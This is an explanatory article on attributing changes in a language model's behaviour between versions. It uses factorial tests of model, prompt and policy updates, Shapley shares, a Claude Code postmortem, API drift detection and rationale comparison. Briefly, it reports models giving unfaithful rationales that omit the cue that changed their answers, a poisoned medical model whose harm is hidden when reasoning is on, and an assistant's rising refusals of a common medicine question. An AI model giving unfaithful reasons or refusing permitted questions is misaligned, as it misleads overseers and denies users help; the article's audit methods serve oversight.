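# Explaining why a language model's response changed between versions

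## What it takes to explain a changed response

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies build chatbots and other assistants on these models and often revise them by training the model further, replacing it, editing the instructions it runs under, or rewriting the rules for its behaviour. Afterwards, the same question can get a different answer. Explaining the change means finding which differences between the old product and the new one caused it. Many models give reasons with their answers, so an obvious first step is to compare the old reasons with the new ones. How much this comparison explains depends on how accurately the reasons describe what produced the answers, and on exactly what one wants to explain.

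Developers need such explanations to decide whether to keep or withdraw an update, and auditors need them to judge whether test results for the old product still apply to the new one. People subject to high-stakes automated decisions also need them, such as a loan applicant whom last month's version would have approved.

In the European Union, some of these people have a legal claim to an explanation. Under *Article 86* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a person significantly harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) kept that date for Article 86 but postponed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk until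 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the right before then. The article does not mention earlier versions of a system, but Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that meeting the Act's expectations after an update requires evidence of what changed and why.

### Versions, updates and an invented pharmacy

A version is the full combination of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), prompts, written policy, settings and surrounding software that produced a response. Two assistants with identical weights are different versions if one has an extra line in its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the user's messages.

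A model update changes the weights, either by training the model further or by replacing it with another. A prompt update changes the instructions that precede the user's message. A policy update changes the written rules for the model's behaviour. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" instead means a system's learned way of choosing actions.) These updates can overlap, because a provider may introduce new rules by putting them in the prompt or by training the model on them, which changes the weights.

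In a hypothetical case, customers ask a pharmacy chain's website assistant whether they may take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet. The old version declines to answer 10% of the time, while the new version declines 80% of the time, with the rationale that the policy forbids individual medication advice. The company replaced the model, rewrote the system prompt and revised the policy text in the same release. The policy revision may have caused the increase, as a manager reading the new rationale would naturally conclude, but nothing so far shows that it did.

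### When a difference counts as a shift

Ciaperoni and colleagues give a formal test for whether there is anything to explain. Take a behaviour that matters, such as refusing, and a metric B that assigns each version a score for it. For two successive versions, M_(t−1) and M_t, the change is

ΔB(M_t) = B(M_t) − B(M_(t−1))

and a behavioural shift has occurred when |ΔB(M_t)| > ε_B, where ε_B is a threshold that depends on the metric and on the use.

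Their illustration, also hypothetical, is a model that gives health advice. It starts out telling users to call for immediate help in 80% of the urgent cases put to it. Further training on medical facts lifts the figure to 90%. Then a prompt that elicits step-by-step reasoning drops it to 20%. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, the rise of 10 points is no shift and the fall of 70 is. (Ciaperoni and colleagues call each stage a checkpoint. The word more often means a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training, and the last stage of their example changed no weights at all.)

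The paper should treat its choice of metric more carefully. It defines the score as the share of prompts on which the response flips, but the percentages are plain rates, which can stay the same even when responses flip. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant used to answer questions about ibuprofen and decline those about paracetamol, and now does the reverse. If customers ask equal numbers of each, the refusal rate is still 50%, even though the response to every question has changed.

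For the single ibuprofen question, B can be the share of repeated runs that end in a refusal. That share rose by 70 points, which is more than any threshold a sensible pharmacy would have set. The pharmacy has to set the threshold before seeing the figures, since otherwise it could choose one that counts any small fluctuation as a shift. The explanation should account for the change in the rate. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and the old version also refused sometimes, so one saved reply from each version shows very little.

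### A contrastive question

"Why does the new version decline where the old one answered?" is what philosophers call a contrastive question, one of the form "Why this rather than that?" The "that" is called the foil, and changing it changes the answer. In an example from the philosopher Khalifa, why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is a different question from why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

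The pharmacy's refusals raise several such questions. One is why the assistant declined to discuss ibuprofen but would give the opening hours. A rule against individual medication advice explains that difference. Another is why the new version declined the ibuprofen question when the old one answered it. The same rule may not explain this change, because the old version may have had it too.

Foils also differ in whether they happened. Someone who looks at one refusal and asks why the assistant didn't answer is comparing the refusal with an answer that never occurred, and has to work out what would have needed to be different. When the question is why a new version refuses a request that the old version answered, both responses occurred, and somebody can look up the configuration that produced the old one.

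Lipton's *Making a Difference* explains what such a comparison requires. Suppose Smith contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, it explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. If Jones also had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's illness but does not explain the contrast. Lipton's general rule, the difference condition, is that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. He takes the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic of the controlled experiment, in which the experimenter looks for the one circumstance that differs between two otherwise similar cases.

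In the pharmacy example, a careful rationale might mention that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure medicines, but this cannot explain the change because it was just as true when the old version was running. If the old policy text already banned individual medication advice, the ban could well be a cause of the new refusals without explaining the change. The explanation would have to be something else that changed, perhaps a new model that follows written rules more closely, or the loss of a line in the system prompt that had encouraged answers to common medicine questions.

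Lipton rejects two simpler accounts. The first explains the new event by itself and adds that, since it happened, the alternative could not have. This fails for two versions of a model, because a refusal in June did nothing to prevent an answer in May. The second, David Lewis's, requires only a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had the alternative happened. This test is too permissive. Smith's syphilis would never have given Jones paresis, so it passes even if Jones had syphilis too. By the same reasoning, the new policy document would explain the pharmacy's change just because it belongs to the new version, even if it repeated the old document word for word.

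Explaining the old answer and the new one separately may not explain the change. An analyst might attribute the old answers to an instruction to be helpful and the new refusals to a ban. Both claims could be true even if both versions contained the instruction and the ban.

Ciaperoni and colleagues make the same point about a method that scores how much each word of a question contributed to the response. Applied only to the updated health model, the method might show heavy weight on words such as "mild" and "wait", but the old model might have weighted them just as heavily. An analyst has to run the method on both models, with the same questions, to see whether weight moved towards those words and away from ones like "chest pain". Separate explanations of the two models are enough if they cover the same candidate causes in the same terms, so that a reader can tell which causes affected each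 model's response, but there is no reason to expect this of explanations written independently.

Making each explanation more complete doesn't help either. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke, whose owner is given a full list of the causes. Many of them are also causes of the car running normally, so removing one might stop the engine from running. Similarly, the pharmacy's refusals depend, among other things, on the model having learnt to follow instructions. Removing that ability would stop the refusals but also make the assistant useless.

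An update changes many things about a model that don't affect a given response, so a real difference between the two versions may not explain why the response changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore ask that a comparative explanation play down differences that persist even where behaviour stayed stable, and that it yield a hypothesis someone can test by intervening.

Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation must say why one thing happened rather than another. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* covers the dispute, including the view that it is merely linguistic. The dispute matters little for changed responses, because asking why a response changed between versions already means comparing the new response with the old one.

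There is seldom just one causal difference, and Lipton leaves open how to handle several. This is the pharmacy's harder problem, because its model, system prompt and policy text all changed in the same release. Each change may have added some refusals, or some may have offset others. For example, the new model might be more willing than the old one to discuss medicines, while the new policy restricts it. Saying only that the policy changed would then be true but badly incomplete, because it would omit the model's opposite effect.

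Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare Smith as he is with Smith had he stayed well. Nobody can run that experiment, so the doctor compares Smith with Jones instead. A company that has kept its old model, prompt and policy is better placed than Smith's doctor, because it can put the same question to the new version with one component changed back.

### Reasons given and causes at work

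The pharmacy can already find a candidate cause in the new version's rationale. A rationale is any text in which a model gives reasons for its response, and whether it could have influenced that response depends on when the model wrote it. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final response. It becomes part of the input from which the model produces the response, so it can influence the response, though it doesn't always. Some providers withhold the chain of thought and show users a summary, which may omit the sentence that influenced the response. A post-hoc explanation is one the model writes after its response, when someone asks for its reasons. It cannot have influenced the response, so it is at best an accurate report of what did.

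A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reports what influenced the response, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. People who cannot see inside a model mostly have to judge a rationale by its plausibility, which makes the two easy to confuse. A policy against individual medication advice is a highly plausible reason for a pharmacy's assistant to decline a question. It would be unfaithful if the new model had learnt in training to decline any question that names two medicines, and would have done so with the policy text deleted. A faithful rationale can also look absurd. Few customers would believe that the word "tablet" had changed the response, even if it had. Experimenters have found unfaithful rationales in practice, in which models left out a cue that had changed their answers.

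A reason can justify a response without having caused it. A pharmacist might turn a customer away because the queue is long, but cite the rule against advising on individual prescriptions. The rule exists and justifies the refusal, but it isn't why the pharmacist refused. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that an assistant's refusal complies with a ban in its policy without learning whether the ban affected the response.

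Even if both versions' rationales are entirely faithful, they may not explain the change. Suppose the old version's stated reason is that the question is common and general information will help, and the new version's is the ban. The old policy may also have contained the ban, because a rule can be in the prompt without influencing the response. An explanation would then have to show why a rule that had no effect before now produces refusals most of the time. The cause would be in the new weights or the new system prompt, neither of which appears in either rationale.

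## Separating model, prompt and policy changes from chance

Suppose someone at the pharmacy asks each version about ibuprofen once, and the old version answers but the new one refuses. If the old version refuses 10% of the time and the new one 80%, this result occurs 72% of the time. An answer followed by a refusal would also occur 9% of the time if both questions went to the old version, and 25% of the time if both went to a version that refuses half the time. One pair of replies therefore can't show how much the refusal rate rose, or even that it rose.

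### Why identical questions get different replies

Most of this variation is deliberate. The software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities the model assigns, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the reply should be the same every time.

Even at temperature zero, a model can reply differently to identical requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking one model 1,000 times, at that setting, for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because the server processes requests in batches with other people's,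 and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds certain numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can slightly change the total, and that can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

This effect is largest where the model is close to undecided between tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it matters for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 or 1. But in models that write a chain of thought, rounding differences in the first tokens can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

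Averaging over many requests cancels out this kind of noise, but not the effect of a lasting change in how the provider runs the model. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 points. If the pharmacy's old replies came from one set-up and its new ones from another, the pharmacy could mistake the effect of the set-up for an effect of the model.

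A provider may also change a model without changing its name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held simulated conversations with ChatGPT-5 about conspiracy theories and delusions, some of them through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. When they tested the same API model name two months apart, the behaviour had completely reversed. So when a company compares replies from before and after its own update, the provider may also have changed the model in between without the company knowing.

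### Repeated samples on matched inputs

The remedy for random variation is to put the same question to both versions many times and report the difference in refusal rates with an interval around it. Suppose the pharmacy runs the ibuprofen question 200 times on each version, and the old one declines 20 times and the new one 160 times. The difference d and its standard error SE, which measures how much d would vary from one such experiment to the next, are

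d = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

SE = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.035

A 95% interval for the rise is d ± 1.96 × SE, which is 70 ± 7 points, or about 63 to 77. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated experiments. The pharmacy can compare this whole range with the threshold it set in advance.

A fair comparison uses the same wording and settings for both versions, apart from any that the update changed. Each run should start a new conversation, because an earlier refusal in the history could influence the next reply. Alternating between the versions over the same few hours helps ensure that a busy server affects both alike.

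If the pharmacy writes ten paraphrases of the ibuprofen question and runs each 20 times, it has 200 replies but has learnt about only one question. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, warns that standard errors which allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times those that treat every reply as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) accounts for this by treating a question and all its paraphrases as one unit when estimating the noise. For tests with several questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between two models on each question before averaging, which removes much of the noise because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

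Testing many questions does not remove the need to ask each one repeatedly. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what happens when companies move to a newer commercial model, cites a measurement on open-weight models in which sampling one response per item missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. The study uses 50 trials per item. It also found that the measured change can depend on the scoring rule. One upgrade lowered a score for following instructions by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under loose scoring. The pharmacy must therefore decide, before it looks at the results, whether a reply counts as a refusal if it declines to advise but then explains how ibuprofen can affect blood pressure.

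A small measured difference doesn't show that nothing changed. If 200 runs per version gave a rise of 2 points, plus or minus 7, the true rise could be as large as 9. So Kaplan reports how large a shift could have gone undetected, and also checks that the method finds no difference between two samples of the same model.

### Eight combinations

The pharmacy now knows that refusals rose, but it changed the model, the system prompt and the policy together. Since it kept the old copies, it can run the question on every combination of old and new parts. With three parts there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, two of which are the old version and the new version themselves. At 200 runs each, that makes 1,600 requests. Suppose the results are these:

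| Parts updated | Declines |
|---|---|
| None (old version) | 10% |
| Model | 20% |
| Prompt | 15% |
| Policy | 30% |
| Model and prompt | 30% |
| Model and policy | 70% |
| Prompt and policy | 40% |
| All three (new version) | 80% |

The experiment is possible only because the provider gives the assistant the policy as a separate text. If the provider had trained the new rules into the weights, it would also have to train a copy of the new model without those rules before anyone could change the policy and keep the rest of the model the same.

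Updating one part at a time adds 10 points for the model, 5 for the prompt and 20 for the policy. That comes to 35, half of the 70 points to be explained. Most of the rest comes from the model and the policy acting together. Under the old policy the new model adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%), while under the new policy it adds 40 (from 30% to 70%). The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

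(70 − 30) − (20 − 10) = 30 points

With 200 runs per combination, the interval around the estimate is about 11 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A new model that follows written rules more closely would produce this pattern when given a stricter rule, but the table doesn't show that this is the cause.

The remaining interactions are 5 points between prompt and model, 5 between prompt and policy, and −5 among all three, which brings the total to 35 + 30 + 5 + 5 − 5 = 70. There is too little data to distinguish any of these three interactions from zero.

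The same is true of the prompt's effect on its own, which is 5 points, plus or minus about 6.5, so the new prompt by itself might have done nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15%, the pharmacy would need nearly 700 runs of each version. It still shouldn't conclude that the prompt is irrelevant, because putting the old prompt back into the new version lowers refusals from 80% to 70%, and that 10-point difference, plus or minus about 8, is just distinguishable from chance.

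How much an update seems to matter also depends on which version it is tested on. Adding the new policy to the old version raises refusals by 20 points, but removing it from the new version lowers them by 50. Undoing only the model update in the new version lowers refusals by 40 points, and undoing only the prompt update lowers them by 10, so the three effects add up to 100. An engineer who tests one change at a time will account for too little of the rise when starting from the old version and too much when starting from the new one.

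Interactions like these occur in real systems. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It counted a regression whenever the older model agreed with the human label and its replacement did not. In nearly all the model families, one prompt led to much higher regression rates than another across the same upgrades.

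Settings can also change the effect of a model update. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share rose, so anyone who tested the update in only one setting would have misjudged it.

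*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) describes a larger version of the pharmacy's experiment. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language models, including tool use, planning instructions and a prompt to reflect after each step. On a question-answering benchmark scored from 0 to 1, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.072 and raised that of a 70-billion-parameter model by the same amount, though the larger model's result comes from a single run. The components don't always interact strongly. For the smaller model, a formula that added up the five components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation between combinations.

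### Dividing the rise into shares

A manager may still want one number for each update. This is usually the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team. In *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) use it to explain why a system's output changed when both the system and its inputs changed. For example, a person's credit score might rise after the lender has changed its scoring model and the person has become richer.

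The calculation starts with the old version and updates one part after another until it reaches the new version. Each part gets credit for the change in the refusal rate at the moment of its update. Because that credit depends on what has already changed, the method goes through every possible order and takes the average. Three parts can be updated in six orders:

| Order of updates | Model | Prompt | Policy |
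|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt, policy | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Model, policy, prompt | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Prompt, model, policy | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Prompt, policy, model | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| Policy, model, prompt | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Policy, prompt, model | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Sum | 155 | 50 | 215 |
| Share (sum ÷ 6) | 25.8 | 8.3 | 35.8 |

In the first row, for example, updating the model raises the refusal rate from 10% to 20%, updating the prompt then raises it to 30%, and updating the policy raises it to 80%. The changes in every row add up to 70 points, so the three shares do too, apart from rounding. With 200 runs per combination, each share is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

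The method also gives no share to a part that didn't change, which agrees with Lipton's difference condition. An unchanged policy would have had a share of zero, however often the new version cited it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) proves this property for a similar method that explains why a model performs worse on new data.

Going back to the old model would lower the pharmacy's refusals by 40 points, not by the model's 25.8-point share. The shares also don't mean that the model caused 25.8 of every 70 additional refusals and the policy caused others, because many of those refusals needed both changes. The method divides the 30-point interaction equally, 15 points to the model and 15 to the policy. This equal split is a rule for assigning credit, and no experiment could show that half of the interaction belongs to each change.

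A share can also be negative. In Liu's experiment with the smaller model, planning instructions had a share of −0.029, so on average they lowered the score. A component like this can still raise the score in some combinations.

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares Shapley shares with a method that changes the causes in one fixed order. That method needs far fewer combinations, but its results depend on the order, so it makes sense when the causes have a natural sequence. The pharmacy's updates all arrived in one release, which leaves no obvious reason to prefer the first row of the table, where the policy gets 50 points, to the last, where it gets 20.

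For the pharmacy, the table of eight refusal rates is more useful than the shares. The policy has the largest share and is the only cause given in the new version's rationale. But with the new policy and the new prompt, the old model would have declined only 40% of the time. The other 40 points of the rise appear only with the new model.

### Three overlapping changes in Claude Code

Anthropic had to separate the effects of several changes in a real product in the spring of 2026. Users were complaining that Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights:

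| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. At the high effort setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In internal tests, medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually reversed the decision.

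The second change was meant to save time and money when users returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every later turn of that session, keeping only the most recent block. Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, since the deletions prevented the system from reusing stored work.

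The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had its own models review the faulty code changes along with the surrounding code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it the day it released Opus 4.7, because that model tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

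These changes affected different users at different times. Someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Someone on the default setting who often came back to old sessions would have seen quality fall in early March, fall again in late March and recover in two steps in April. Together, such reports had no single starting date or common symptom, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it had trouble telling the early reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff were also poorly placed to notice the problems because, as InfoQ (2026) reported, they were using different builds of the program.

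Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests after each removal. The same approach works for single clauses of a policy. One of Anthropic's tests showed that the length limit lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit. The postmortem gives no confidence interval for this figure, and anyone who tries many lines on many tests will find some drops by chance. But the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

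An effect this small is easy to miss. A company would need almost 3,000 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 77%, though running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. Removing one line at a time also has the limitation shown in the pharmacy example. Anthropic says the limit caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes, and removing single lines doesn't show which changes those were.

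No rationale could have revealed the deletion bug. A model writes its reasons from its weights and the text it receives, and the software removed the old reasoning before the text reached Claude. If someone had asked Claude why it was repeating an edit, it could have inspected the files and the remaining conversation and given a sensible reason, but nothing there showed that anything was missing. Comparing this rationale with one from before 26 March wouldn't have helped either, since the deletion would have appeared in neither. The evidence was in the program's code and the requests it sent. The length limit, by contrast, was in the text Claude received, so Claude could have cited it in a rationale.

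### When the old version is gone

Outsiders usually cannot rerun an old version, but they can study records of what it did if someone kept them. During the Claude Code episode, a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, her audit found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. These symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later account, although the postmortem didn't confirm all her claims. Such logs cover whatever tasks people happened to be doing, so differences between them may come from the tasks rather than the tool.

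It is better to collect replies for this comparison before anything changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to compare two sets of replies to the same prompts, one of which can be an earlier sample from the same API. The test measures how often two replies have the same token in the same position, and uses this to check whether replies differ more between the sets than within each set. With about ten replies per prompt, it typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

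Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which makes monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They averaged these for each token over two periods and measured the gap between the averages. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they shuffled the records between the periods many times and counted how often the shuffled gap was at least as large. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. The researchers also monitored 189 API services for more than four months, using a stricter alarm rule that flagged 37 suspected changes. They asked some providers what had happened. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

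Most APIs return only text. To detect changes in these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

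None of these tests identifies which part changed, and an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the provider replaced the model. Honest providers use different temperatures, add their own system prompts and penalise repeated words, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to allow for these differences when checking whether a provider may be sending some requests to a cheaper model. It uses a copy of the advertised model's weights to score how surprising each reply would be if it came from that model. It then corrects for any shift that affects all the replies and counts those that remain very surprising.

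In the method's main trials, a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests. The method detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the models and the type of request, and raised false alarms at most 7% of the time on services that had not substituted a model. In one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the method never detected the substitution.

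A sensitive alarm also gives little indication of whether the change matters. A change that alters the reply to "x" may not affect the pharmacy's refusal rate, so the pharmacy would still need saved replies to its own questions. Those replies should come from the website assistant, because an API can behave differently from a product that uses the same model. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API.

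The pharmacy could also end up in an outsider's position if it rents its model from a provider that withdraws the old one, because it could no longer run any combination that includes the old model. It would still have the old version's logged refusal rate of 10%, and it could measure the four combinations with the new model, at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. These would show that switching models added 10 points and that the new prompt and policy then added 60. The pharmacy would probably attribute almost all of the increase to the new prompt and policy, because it couldn't find out that they would have added only 30 points with the old model.

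## Comparing two versions' rationales side by side

The pharmacy's eight refusal rates show how much each update mattered, but not why the new model and the new policy together produce so many refusals. The versions' rationales may suggest an answer. Reading one old rationale beside one new one is a poor way to find it, because a model that varies its replies will vary its reasons too. A sounder comparison has eight steps:

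1. Put the same inputs to both versions.
2. Ask both for reasons in the same words and at the same point, either before or after the response.
3. Collect several rationales per input from each version.
4. Replace the versions' names with neutral labels and shuffle the rationales.
5. Split each rationale into separate claims, with one reason in each.
6. Match claims that give the same reason in different words.
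7. Compare how often each reason appears in the two versions' rationales.
8. Check any differences on new inputs.

The request for reasons can distort the results. If it mentions the policy, both rationales probably will too. Comparing an old rationale written before the response with a new one written after it would also be misleading because, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model that has to give a score before its reasons commits to the score and then makes up reasons to justify it. Asking for reasons first can also affect the response, so the pharmacy should check that doing this doesn't change its refusal rates.

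Neutral labels matter because anyone who expects the new version to be stricter may read strictness into its rationales. Model names also often reveal a model's size or speciality, so when Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare the reasoning of other models in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, they gave each of those models a codename such as "Omelet".

### Two rationales from the pharmacy

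Suppose the old version answers the ibuprofen question and the new one declines it, each with three reasons. Matching their claims gives this:

| Old rationale | New rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | The policy forbids individual medication advice. | New reason |
| This is a common question, so general information will help. | (none) | Dropped reason |
| I should add that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure tablets. | The main danger is that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure tablets. | Reweighted reason |
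| A pharmacist can check the customer's other medicines. | The pharmacy team can review everything the customer takes. | Rewording |

Two claims count as the same reason if they rest on the same fact and support the same conclusion. Both versions refer the customer to a pharmacist for the same reason, so only the wording of that claim has changed. Both also mention the drug interaction, but the old version answers the question and adds the interaction as a caution, while the new version gives it as a reason for refusing.

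Software that measures how similar two texts are can't reliably make these distinctions. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered programming problems step by step and measured how far the wording of the models' rationales moved from the original, on a scale where 0 means identical and anything above about 0.30 sounds noticeably different. More than half of the rationales that moved by at least 0.30 came with code that still passed the original tests. By this measure, a rewording could look like a change of reason, so the person or model matching the claims has to compare what they mean.

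To see how common each difference is, suppose the pharmacy collects 200 rationales from each version, with 20 refusals from the old version and 160 from the new one, as before. The table gives the share of rationales that contain each reason:

| Reason | Old, all 200 | New, all 200 | Old, 20 refusals | New, 160 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids individual advice | 9% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
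| The question is common | 81% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Ibuprofen can weaken the tablets | 20% | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| A pharmacist can check other medicines | 48% | 52% | 50% | 51% |

The old version also cited the policy when it refused, although the single pair made the policy look like a new reason. The new version cites it eight times as often because it refuses eight times as often. Among refusals alone, the only clear change is that the share citing the drug interaction rises by 50 points, plus or minus about 19. This suggests the hypothesis that the new model treats the interaction as disqualifying, whereas the old model usually left it out. A manager would draw a different hypothesis from the single pair. Testing whether the interaction influenced the refusals takes a separate experiment.

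Reasons vary with responses in real models too. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and rate each one from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Within each of four models that Guo examined closely, complaints about how a paper evaluated its results were 13 to 20 percentage points more common in reviews with a rating of 1 or 2 than in those with a 3 or 4. A strict version's reviews would therefore contain more of these complaints than a lenient version's, even if both versions complained equally often at each rating.

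Guo's study also applies the whole procedure on a large scale. All twenty models reviewed the same 24 papers on the same form, and another model split the reviews into single points and sorted them into 14 kinds of weakness and 11 kinds of strength. The share of papers rated 3 or 4 fell from 82% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 12% with Opus 5.5. Opus 4.6 questioned a paper's novelty in 18% of its reviews, and the later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%. But Opus 4.6 doubted a paper's significance in 41% of its reviews and Opus 5.5 in only 21%, so the stricter version did not raise every complaint more often.

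Differences in list length complicate such counts. After Guo had critiques of a larger set of papers rewritten in a neutral style that kept every technical point, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. A longer list is more likely to include any given complaint, which may explain part of the rise in doubts about novelty but can't explain the fall in doubts about significance. To allow for length, a comparison can also report each reason as a share of all the reasons given.

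Sometimes a model's responses change while its rationales stay much the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three openly available models score research proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it still listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. The fault was in how it converted its assessment into a score, so comparing the assessments would have missed it. However, Guo notes that in two of the three model families, most score changes of at least one point came with a change in the defects the model cited.

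### Errors in labelling

A language model usually does the splitting and matching, because few people want to read 400 rationales. It makes mistakes, and one way to estimate how often is to have a second model or a person label the same rationales. Raw agreement can look better than it is. If two judges each find a reason in 70% of rationales, they will agree 58% of the time even if they label at random (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

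κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Judges who agreed 90% of the time in this example would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.76.

Agreement depends heavily on what the judges have to label. Guo's two labelling models reached a kappa of 0.85 when they sorted weaknesses into kinds. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), Claude and Gemini labelled 3,000 reasoning traces from models that were given a false statement about an image. They agreed on 89.5% of the labels for how the trace dealt with the statement (kappa 0.86), but kappa was only 0.35 for whether the trace noted the conflict between the statement and the image. The pharmacy needs labels of this second kind, because it has to count whether a text mentions something.

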